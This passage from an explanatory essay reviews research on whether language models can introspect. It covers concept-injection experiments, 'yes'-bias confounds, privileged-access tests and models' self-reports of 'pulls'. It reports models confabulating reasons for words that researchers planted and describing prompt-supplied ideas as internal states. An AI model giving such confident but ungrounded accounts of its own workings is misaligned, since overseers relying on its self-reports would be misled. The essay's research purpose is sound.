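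The internality criterion rules out reports that a model bases on reading its own replies. But a report produced by a bias acting directly on its words meets both the grounding and internality criteria. To exclude such reports, Lindsey needs a further criterion, metacognitive representation. The model must represent something like "a thought about love" before or while it makes the report, not just have an urge to say "love".

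Lindsey tests for introspection indirectly, by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought rather than what it is thinking about. The injected concept supplies the word "love" but not the word "yes", so answering correctly seems to need another step. Singh and colleagues doubt that this step requires the model to represent its own state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector's size exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect interventions reliably through a direct causal path, without monitoring the state as such.

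Singh and colleagues compare what an accurate report can lack to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. All language models use their activations, even to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The researchers therefore require second-order representations (internal states that represent other internal states), and think that accuracy alone can never show that a model has them.

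How much this matters depends on what we want from the report. A reliable threshold rule would be enough if we want a warning when a model is biased, but not if we want to say that the model is aware of its bias.

### What can the model learn that an observer can't?

Privileged access is a different standard for introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, in reply to Comșa and Shanahan, who had counted Gemini's guess about its own temperature setting as introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then correctly report a fever, and the fever is a cause of her report, but she hasn't introspected.

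Under one proposed definition, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes.

To test the temperature example, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs per prompt at each setting. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. The requested style affected their answers far more than the actual temperature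 did.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and asked each model to judge the temperature used to generate its own sentences and the other models' sentences. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than chance.

This is good evidence against calling Gemini's guess introspection, but weaker evidence about biases in general. The software divides the logits by the temperature after the network has computed them, so the setting never appears in the activations. A model could detect it only indirectly, for instance if the sampled words were often ones to which it had assigned low probability. Steering in the middle layers should be easier to detect.

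*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses a strict version of the criterion, in which the model can access a quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably recover it. The researchers told four open-weight models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations, such as how positively the model represented the sentence. The models didn't know what the score measured and couldn't raise it by changing the sentence. Some settings produced statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. However, the experiment tests control, which is probably harder than reporting.

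The most direct evidence for privileged access comes from Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward*. They found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model did, even when the second model was trained on the first one's behaviour. One objection, which Lindsey attributes to earlier work by Song and co-workers, is that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. Singh and colleagues add that a model might succeed by simulating its own response. That would be privileged access, but a model could use such a simulation to predict that it will hedge without noticing any pull towards hedging.

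The two standards therefore exclude different reports:

| How the report arises | Lindsey's criterion that excludes it | Could it tell us more than an observer could? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads its own text | Internality | No |
| The model repeats its training | Grounding | Yes, if the observer doesn't know the training |
| The model infers what anyone could infer | Grounding | No |
| The bias acts on the report's words | Metacognitive representation | Yes |
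| The model registers the bias | None | Yes |

A model could report on itself more accurately than every observer and still be repeating a stored statement. Privileged access is necessary for the access claim in its useful sense, but not sufficient.

### Can a model reach its own past states?

Some people reject the access claim for a simpler reason. They say a language model takes only text as input and starts over with each token, so it has no information about its earlier processing beyond what the text shows. If this were right, a model could detect a past bias only from its replies.

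But the attention step gives later tokens access to more than earlier words. At each layer, the network uses the residual-stream vector h at every position to compute a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q h, k = W_K h, v = W_V h

The three matrices are fixed weights. Position i compares its query with the keys at its own position and all earlier ones, and gives position j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

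where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The attention step then fetches the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. So a key helps determine whether later positions retrieve information from an earlier one, and the value determines what they get.

Keys and values are computed from the residual stream, which by the middle layers contains much more than the token's identity. It can include inferences about the conversation and predictions of what the network will write next. If researchers steer the network while it processes a passage, the keys and values change even though the text is the same. Without steering, the text and the weights determine the keys and values, so an outsider with a copy of the weights could recompute them. The model's advantage is that it has already computed them, and its later layers may have learned to use them.

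This access is limited. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector entering that layer, so information can move to later positions and higher layers but never to lower ones. No attention step reads the last layer's output. If we add half a point to the logit of "Perhaps" after that layer, as in the earlier example, the change doesn't directly affect any key or value, so the model could discover the bias only from the words it has written.

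The sampled token preserves very little information about the computation that produced it. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector used to make the choice has thousands of components. A "Perhaps" that the bias caused looks exactly like one that would have appeared anyway. In our example, the bias raised the probability of "Perhaps" from 24.5 to 34.8 per cent, so seeing the word once would raise the odds of a bias by a factor of only about 1.4, even for a reader who knew both figures.

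A bias that enters in the middle layers has many more ways to reach a later report. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel repeats an argument that information can take C(m+n, n) paths to a point m positions later and n layers higher. For ten positions and ten layers, that is 184,756 paths. This answers the claim that introspection on past states is impossible, but it doesn't show whether information about the bias travels along these paths and affects the report.

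Training shapes keys and values to help the network produce the right later tokens, which doesn't generally guarantee that they carry a trace of a bias. They will do so reliably only if the trace is useful or comes along with something else. The part of the network that produces self-reports then has to read the trace instead of relying on a familiar phrase.

Lindsey suggests that one reason models might learn to consult their earlier states is that it would help them recognise words a user has inserted into their replies. When he planted an odd word in Opus 4.1's reply, the model usually called it an accident, but it did so less often if he had injected the matching concept at earlier positions. Injecting the concept after the planted word had no similar effect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, likewise found that a Qwen model could detect an injected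 vector that they had removed before asking about it. With one description of the injection, the model's probability of saying "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3 per cent to 39.9 per cent when they added a document explaining how models could introspect.

Even a model that reads its past states could have trouble reporting a bias from training. The biased network produced those states, and they don't include what it would have computed without the bias. The model might correctly read from them that it was about to hedge, but to know that something had pulled it towards hedging, it would also need some idea of what it would otherwise have said.

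## Can models notice a push that researchers have inserted?

Researchers know when they have inserted a push, so they can measure both rates in the likelihood ratio. Lindsey did this for Anthropic's Claude models using a method called concept injection. He added a concept's steering vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey makes his vectors by subtraction, much as in the earlier examples of steering. For "bread", he takes the activations at the last token before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request about 100 other words, such as "desks", "fog" and "justice". He makes vectors for 50 words this way.

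The model then reads a message in which an interpretability researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its mind and says that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and half will be controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In injection trials, Lindsey starts adding the vector at the line break before this question and keeps adding it while the model writes its answer. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination.

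Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. A successful answer must be coherent and name the right concept, but only after saying "yes".

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, the best setting was a strength of 2 (4 worked about as well) at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production versions of the Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

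Some of the successful answers resemble the reports of pulls that models give in ordinary conversation. When researchers added the vector for "secrecy", Opus 4.1 wrote of "a pull toward considering what stays unexamined or unspoken". That roughly matches the content of the push, but the experiment can only verify that the model noticed something and named it. Lindsey warns that models may make up the other details, so the word "pull" doesn't show that the push registered as a pull.

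The model usually reports detecting nothing when the push is weak, and when it is strong the concept dominates the answer. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger pushes often produced garbled text. The model can also deny the push while showing its effects. In one trial with "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. With a push at a later layer, it denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then commented that this was odd.

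Detection also depends on the type of vector. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random vectors, which have no known meaning, in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8.

The absence of false positives seems to come from post-training. Pretrained models without it often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and none did better with a push than without one. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also gave many false positives. The 20 per cent figure therefore means little without control trials for the same model.

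### How strong is the evidence from a "yes" or a "no"?

Even with no false positives in 100 trials, the true rate may be above zero. If a model falsely says yes with probability f, its chance of getting through 100 independent control trials without a mistake is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. This is still about 5 per cent when f is 3 per cent, so we can take 3 per cent as an upper bound. The likelihood ratio for a successful report is then

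P(report | push) / P(report | no push) ≥ 0.20 / 0.03 ≈ 6.7

If the probability of a push is 0.2 beforehand, one such report raises it to at least 0.63. In the earlier example of a model that had learned to talk about pulls, one report raised it only to 0.22.

The 20 per cent figure is also uncertain. It comes from about ten successes in 50 trials, at a setting that Lindsey chose because it gave the best results. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 33 per cent. At 11 per cent, the ratio would be just under 4, and the probability would rise only to about a half.

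Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran many more control trials. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and asked each model what it saw, whether it had an injected thought and what the thought was. Gemma-3-27B, looking at a plain grey image, reported 44.7 per cent of the injections. In 34.7 per cent of trials it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It gave three false positives in 972 control trials, so its false-positive rate is probably below 0.8 per cent, which would make a "yes" more than 50 times as likely with an injection as without one.

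That ratio holds only for that prompt. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt and showed Gemma pictures of objects without injecting anything, it still reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of them. For example, it said the thought was "temptation" when shown an apple. At that false-positive rate, a "yes" is almost no evidence of a push, however often the model detects real ones.

People who ask a model about a pull don't usually explain concept injection first. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes about twice as often with a push (42 per cent of trials) as without one (20 per cent). Only two of the 50 replies with a push gave any sign that the model was aware of the injected concept.

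A "no" is much weaker evidence, even with Lindsey's original prompt. If Opus 4.1 misses about 80 per cent of pushes and almost never gives a false positive, its answer will be no about 80 per cent of the time with a push and nearly 100 per cent of the time without one. The ratio of these rates is 0.8, so a "no" lowers the probability of a push from 0.20 to 0.17. We therefore learn very little from a model's report that it notices no pull, even if it can sometimes notice one.

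Models tend to miss the same pushes again and again, so a model may deny a real push every time we ask. If the misses were independent, repeating the question would help, and ten denials in a row would bring the probability down to about 0.03. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five answers for each of 150 concepts, Gemma succeeded in 32.1 per cent of trials. If every concept had been equally easy to notice, Gemma would have identified about 128 of them at least once, but it identified only 70. Lindsey also found that models miss some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others.

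### Disowning a planted word

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a particular sentence, planted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it had not, but did so less often if he had injected the vector for "bread" while it was reading the sentence.

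He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He also injected vectors for other words to check that the model wasn't just responding to any interference, and the matching vector reduced the denials more. He also checked that the model could copy the sentence correctly while the vector was active. The effect was largest when the vector was injected just over halfway through the network, and injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect. Noticing an injected thought and recognising one's own words therefore probably rely on different mechanisms.

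When the model accepts the planted word as its own, it also makes up a reason why the word came to mind. In one example, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it backed away from its explanation, which it seemed to find bizarre. These explanations resemble those of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study who said they had named Tide because their mothers used it.

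This is fairly good evidence that the model draws on its earlier states, but its claim to have meant the word is false, because Lindsey wrote that word. A report that depends on an internal state can therefore be wrong about what caused the words. For example, a model that says a pull made it hedge could be right that it was inclined to hedge but wrong about why.

### Does steering just make the model say "yes"?

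Steering can make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection or confusion?* tested this on Mistral Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, by injecting a vector for text in capital letters and asking the model either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. As the injection grew stronger, the score for "yes" rose relative to "no" in much the same way on both questions. At one intermediate strength, the model said yes to the question about the thought and no to the sum, which could be mistaken for introspection.

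Lindsey's own check for this bias used 20 unrelated questions and found no increase in affirmative answers. But counting answers can hide a shift in the logits. If d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and these are the only two possible answers, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose steering adds 4 to d for every question. The table shows the effect on a question the model is fairly sure about and on one it is very sure about.

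| Question | d without push | P(yes) | d with push | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 27% |
| Does 1 + 1 = 3? | −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |

The same uninteresting shift produces both rows. The first looks rather like Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1, while the second would look like a clean control in any experiment of ordinary size.

The shift that Hahami and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B was close to this. With their strongest push at the first layer, d rose by 3.19 for the question about an injected thought and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Before this comparison, the model had seemed to detect the strongest push with 97.3 per cent accuracy. But that figure measured movement towards "yes" from the model's usual answer. Because d started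 at −3.96, the average answer was still no after the rise of 3.19.

*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open-weight models and suggests a slightly different explanation, that steering makes models less sure of whatever they would otherwise have said. On reversed factual questions, where the right answer was yes ("Is the Earth round?"), steering pushed several models towards "no", which a general preference for "yes" can't explain. The shift was largest on the questions the model had been most confident about, although some models didn't fit this pattern.

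According to the essay, when a model says yes and names the right concept, the vector supplies the name directly. When the question named a concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", the models were no more likely to say yes if the vector was for "oceans" than if it was for an unrelated concept.

This last result is evidence against the models knowing what the push contained, but they might still have detected that something was unusual. On average, the push moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions, but the difference ranged from +4.14 for one small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. Each model's average also covers 35 settings, made up of seven layers at five strengths. If a model could notice pushes at only one setting, as the narrow range in Lindsey's experiments suggests it might, a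 shift of 2 logits there would add less than 0.06 to its average.

For other models, there is better evidence that a "yes" isn't just a side effect of steering. In experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, none of the injections made Gemma-3-27B change a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions. These are counts of answers too, so they could have missed a small shift. The researchers also tested whether the vector supplies the concept's name. They applied the same push and asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact concept word in 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 31.3 per cent when asked about an injected thought. If the vector simply made the word more likely wherever it could fit, the two rates should have been closer.

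Gemma was the only one of the six models to show this advantage, though one of the others couldn't follow the comparison prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 per cent of the injections and gave no false positives, but it named the concept less often than it did when asked for the first word that came to mind.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used control questions that were more like the real one. For instance, they asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B whether a thought had been put into another model and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The models said yes to these less often than they reported thoughts injected into themselves. Neither gave a false positive, but the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent for Qwen, which had only 30 control trials, and about 6 per cent for Llama, which had 50.

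*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce this result, with no successes in 400 injection trials, even after its author tried several layers and many strengths. That attempt used two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, whereas Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, so the two results may be compatible. Together, they suggest the ability is easy to miss or depends heavily on the setup.

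### Asking which sentence contains the push

Researchers can also avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking a question that isn't yes-or-no. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. They injected each sentence in turn, so the model couldn't work out the answer from a sentence's wording or position. It picked the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

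They also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy reached 83 per cent for strengths of 3 and 7, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model had seemed unable to detect a push at all, but it could therefore use information about the push's location and strength.

However, the model did best at both tasks when the push came in the first few of its 32 layers. Accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8 for finding the sentence and beyond layer 10 for comparing strengths. Lindsey's best results came from much later in the network. A push in the first few layers acts on something close to the representation of the words themselves, so the model may treat the sentence as if it contained an odd word. Singh and colleagues found that models don't reliably distinguish an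 injection from an altered input.

The model might also have picked the altered sentence because it stood out, without representing it as the one with an injected thought. To test this, one could keep the injection and ask which sentence was the most abstract or surprising. If the model chose the altered sentence again, its success at finding the "injected thought" would be much less impressive. Hahami and colleagues don't report such a test.

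### Removing the push before asking

In most of these experiments the push is still active when the model answers, so it can affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid this by removing the push before they ask the question. They add a vector to the middle third of a Qwen model's layers while the model processes a first message and a fixed reply, and they store the keys and values from that turn. Then they remove the vector, ask whether the model detects an injected thought, supply the words "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

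The model writes nothing while the vector is active, so there is no steered text that could reveal the push. Information about the push can reach the answer only through the stored keys and values. In a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, a member of the team argues that steering during the answer adds a lot of noise to the logits and makes it impossible to tell whether the model identified a concept or the vector supplied its name.

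With no further help, the push barely changes the answer, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. In an earlier experiment by vgel, injecting "cat" raised it from 0.150 to 0.522 per cent. Nobody would notice such small differences by reading a few answers. When the team adds the introspection document mentioned in the previous section, the probability is 0.8 per cent without the push and 39.9 per cent with it. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" rises from 1.5 to about 50, although the push and the network's weights are the same.

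Other things help besides the document. The team tested four descriptions of the intervention, each with no document and with each of five documents. They measured accuracy by averaging the rate of correct answers when there was a push and the rate when there was none.

- With an accurate description of the injection and no document, accuracy was 50.1 per cent, which is chance. The document about introspection raised it to about 70 per cent, while texts on gardening and other subjects left it at 57 per cent or less.
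- With a false description, which told the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, the document about introspection gave 84 per cent.
- With a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68 per cent without a document and 84 per cent with meaningless filler text.

The model evidently doesn't know what sort of intervention took place, since it did at least as well with the false description. The vague question is also easier, because a concept still active in the stored states may simply be salient, and a model could report it without recognising that anyone had put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this.

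They also checked for a bias towards "yes". On questions with obvious answers, the push changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence against a bias, because a large change in the odds can barely move a very low probability. With the introspection document, the push multiplied the odds of "yes" to the question about injection by about 80. The same increase in odds for "Can humans breathe underwater?" would change the probability by less than 0.2 points if it started below about 1 in 40,000, and a model could easily assign a probability that low. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the push raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several prompt conditions, this was a larger increase than for the question about injection.

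The model's ability to identify the concept is harder to explain away. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled the order between repetitions and asked for the number of the injected one. The model's prediction, read from one of the last layers, was right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming", 89 per cent for "death" and 86 per cent for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". A preference for "yes" or general uncertainty can't explain how the model found the right number in a shuffled list, and the vector was no longer being added when it answered. Information about the concept must therefore have survived in the stored states and affected the answer. But the same could happen if the earlier conversation had been about death, so the model can identify the concept without representing it as something injected.

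The best prompt for one model can be the worst for another. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 per cent accuracy with the accurate description and the introspection document. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. If a model denies a suspected pull, the wording of the question may be the reason, and researchers can't tell without trials on known pushes.

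## Do models know what is pushing them, or only that something is unusual?

The report "I notice a pull towards hedging" contains two claims, that something is influencing the model's words and that it is pushing them towards hedging. When researchers introduce the influence themselves, they can check each claim separately. Models are much better at detecting an influence than at identifying it.

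Lederman and Mahowald made this comparison with 821 common nouns, extending Lindsey's 50 words, and injected the matching vectors into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths. At best, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent, and neither reported one in a control trial. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent.

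When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" nearly three-quarters of the time, although "apple" was not among the 821 concepts. With pushes of moderate strength at fairly early layers, "apple" made up more than 85 per cent of its wrong guesses.

This result is a problem for the argument from consistency. Qwen kept reporting a thought about apples when there was a push and not otherwise, so the report was good evidence that something had happened. But it would have been wrong every time to take the repetition as a sign that Qwen could identify what was pushing it.

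"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word. Without steering, it gives "apple" a probability of 96.9 per cent when told "Name a word". Steering also made it claim a special interest in fruits in 22.7 per cent of trials, which it normally denies. But a default word can't fully explain the wrong guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01 per cent after the same instruction, and "apple" was still its most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself might favour the word.

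They call the models' ability content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect an anomaly without identifying its content. They compare the models' wrong guesses to the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave.

### What a named pull is worth

How much we should trust the name Qwen gives depends on which name it is. Suppose that its best rates for detection and naming came from the same settings (they may not have). Out of every 100 detections, about 26 would then come with the right name, 55 with "apple", which would always be wrong, and 19 with some other wrong name. So when Qwen named anything other than "apple", it would be right in about 26 cases out of 45, or 58 per cent, which is quite good for a choice among 821 concepts.

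So the name a model gives for a bias is strong evidence when the model rarely gives that name by mistake. Given Mythos Preview's character training and constitution, "hedging" and "caution" could easily be its usual guesses, which would make them weak evidence. A report of a pull towards something that nobody has written about, such as naming rivers in alphabetical order, would be better evidence that the named bias exists. To judge how strongly "hedging" supports the presence of a hedging bias, we would need to know how often the model says it when the bias is something else or when there is none.

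### Where the name comes from

Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen only while it read the prompt, not while it answered. It detected the push about as often as when steering continued during the answer, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the vector was injected at layer 50 or later. They conclude that the model doesn't settle on its guess when it detects the push, and that continued steering helps produce the guess afterwards.

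This conclusion is more convincing for the later layers than for the earlier ones. For pushes at layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. It did make a difference at the later layers, but Qwen hardly detects anything at some of them. At layer 80, it reported 2.4 per cent of pushes with continued steering and 3.6 per cent without.

The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Qwen often indicated in its first token whether it had detected a thought. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words in. Correct names usually came later, after about 15 words for pushes at layer 20 and about 43 for pushes at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to the model giving its default guess unless the steering is strong enough to divert it. So if a model names its pull only after several sentences of self-description,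 the bias may have supplied the name while the model was writing.

Lederman and Mahowald also primed the model by replacing its scripted "Ok" with the name of the injected concept, such as "Blood", before the researcher asks about an injected thought. If the model recognises an injection by its content, having just seen the word might help it notice the injection. If it only registers that something is unusual, the word should help it name the concept but do little to help it notice the injection. They take their experiments together to support this second, content-agnostic view, but the primed trials are hard to interpret on their own. "Blood" is a strange reply to a researcher's introduction, so the text is now unusual too, and a model that names blood might just be repeating the last odd word it saw.

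Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence against the content-agnostic view. Their Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine after they had removed the vector. Lederman and Mahowald find this striking, but reply that information about a concept can persist without being available to whatever process detects the injection.

The two results may also differ because one test asked the model to name the concept and the other asked it to choose from a list. Choosing is easier, just as people often recognise an actor's name they couldn't recall. An open question also lets the model fall back on "apple", which a list can prevent by leaving that word out. A model might therefore be able to identify the content of a push better than its unprompted descriptions suggest.

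Even "content-agnostic" detection depends on the kind of disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a task in which the model sees ten labelled words and must say which one researchers have disturbed, or answer "none". With concept vectors and the labels 0 to 9, Qwen3-4B found the right word in 48 per cent of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 72 per cent and Gemma-3-12B in 84 per cent. With random vectors of the same size, they found it in 0.8, 6.7 and 0 per cent respectively, and they reported a disturbance no more often than when there was none.

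The study concludes that the models' response depends on what researchers inject, and not only on whether they inject something. This is right, but it doesn't show that the models can tell which concept was injected, because a detector can respond to some vectors and not others without identifying them. The comparison also favours concept vectors, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials but did not select among the random vectors. A random vector may have little overlap with the directions that later layers use, which would leave the network little to detect.

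### Asking about somebody else's thoughts

If a model reports an injected thought because it looked inward, it shouldn't give the same answer about another model. Lederman and Mahowald showed their models a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI model whether it detects an injected thought, and then asked whether that other model had received one. They steered only the model reading the transcript, which had no evidence that the other model had received an injected thought.

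At many layers, Qwen said yes to the third-person question about as often as to the question about itself, and at some strengths it said yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this casts doubt on the first-person reports at those layers. Qwen still had a first-person advantage at fairly early layers, which they took as a sign of "direct access" to its states in a previous version of their paper.

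They later lost confidence in this reading. The transcript prompt is much longer than the original question, so they wrote equally long prompts describing a conversation with "yourself". Reports at the early layers dropped for these prompts too, which suggests that prompt length mattered more than whose thought the prompt was about. They then wrote a short third-person prompt asking Qwen about thoughts injected into another speaker called Chat. Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long transcript, but still often significantly less than when asked about itself.

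The absurd question about Donald Trump and the cow roughly shows how much steering can make Qwen agree with whatever the prompt suggests. Qwen always answered no without steering, but said yes in up to 12 to 16 per cent of trials with it, compared with 30 to 60 per cent when asked about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether Qwen was seeing images, could feel its hands, could touch things or could see the user's face. Steering made it somewhat more willing to claim such experiences, though less willing than it was to claim an injected thought. They think this pattern fits a model with some genuine access to its states.

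It also fits a model with none. The idea that Trump is influencing a cow is much less plausible than an injected thought, so an equal shift in the logits would raise the probability of "yes" by fewer percentage points, as with the false sum 1 + 1 = 3. The comparison with Chat is better because the two questions are roughly equally plausible. In that comparison, the first-person advantage is smaller and depends on the wording.

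### When the prompt supplies the obsession

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect something and ask how much the models know about it. Singh and colleagues ask what the detection consists of. In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could answer every question correctly by relying on either one.

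To separate the two, they added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They left the activations alone and instead used about twenty sentences at the start of the user's message to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, couldn't stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every response. The usual introduction about injected thoughts followed. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, justice and Zurich. The obsession may make the model's state unusual, but its source is visible in the text.

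They tested five models. When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that it hadn't, the three with results in the appendix claimed an injection this often:

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Obsession in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result most clearly, with very few false positives and a fair number of detections. They too reported injected thoughts when the obsession came from the prompt.

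For Gemma, a "yes" was more than four times as likely after the obsessive text as after a real injection. But the models had no way of saying "you put this idea in my head by writing it down". Forced to choose between an injected thought and nothing at all, a sensible reader might also pick the injected thought. The harder test is the one that offers prompt manipulation as a third answer. With a conversational version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

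| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Put an obsession in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a vector, Llama identified the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported the injection. With a plainer version of the instructions, its accuracy was close to chance overall, and it chose "injection" too often.

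The other four models did no better when given three answers to choose from. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B gave that answer in 91.2 per cent of injection trials and in all the remaining trials. After an injection, Llama 3.1 8B answered "injection" in 28.9 per cent of trials and "prompt manipulation" in 30.0 per cent. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell injection from prompt manipulation.

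Singh and colleagues conclude that these models' reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity, whether in the text or in an altered activation. This matters for Mythos Preview's remark about hedging, because the model had the constitution in its context when it made the remark. A passage warning about over-caution is a much weaker cue than twenty sentences about sushi, but it could also lead a model to describe an idea from the prompt as something it found in itself.

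The three-answer test has a problem, though. When the prompt repeatedly told Llama 3.1 70B that it was obsessed with a concept, in 55 per cent of trials the model still answered that nothing had happened. It chose the prompt as the cause in 27.7 per cent, barely more than the 22.3 per cent when the prompt was normal. If a model can't classify a manipulation that it could spot by reading alone, without introspection, its failure to distinguish that manipulation from an injection may reflect how well it follows the instructions more than what it can detect.

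The same table gives some evidence that Llama's reports reflect the source of the interference, and not only that something is odd. When Llama reported any interference, it called it an injection 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent of the time after the obsessive prompt. The difference is modest, the results vary a lot between concepts, and the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which the model was most often correct.

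Most of the models detected injections best when the vector was added very early, at layer 2 of 80 for Llama 3.1 70B, where an injection is easy to confuse with a change to the input words. Lindsey's best results for Claude came from much later layers, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-answer test on the model he used.

Singh and colleagues claim only that success in the original experiment isn't enough to show that models can introspect. They don't claim to have shown that models can't, and they expect that training could teach a model to separate injections from prompts. They also deny that passing their test would prove introspection, since a model could learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring its own states. And a model that did monitor its states might know what they contained without knowing whether they came from the prompt or from a researcher.

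### Predicting labels made from activations

They have a related objection to experiments in which models predict labels that researchers compute from the models' activations. As we have seen, a model can often guess such labels from the sentence alone. In another version of the task, Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups by their position along the main direction in which a model's activations vary (the first principal component). This direction has no obvious meaning, so a correct prediction looks more like self-knowledge.

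Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on representations of the sentences' words from before any layer had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as Llama did. So the main direction must reflect something visible in the input, even if nobody has a name for it.

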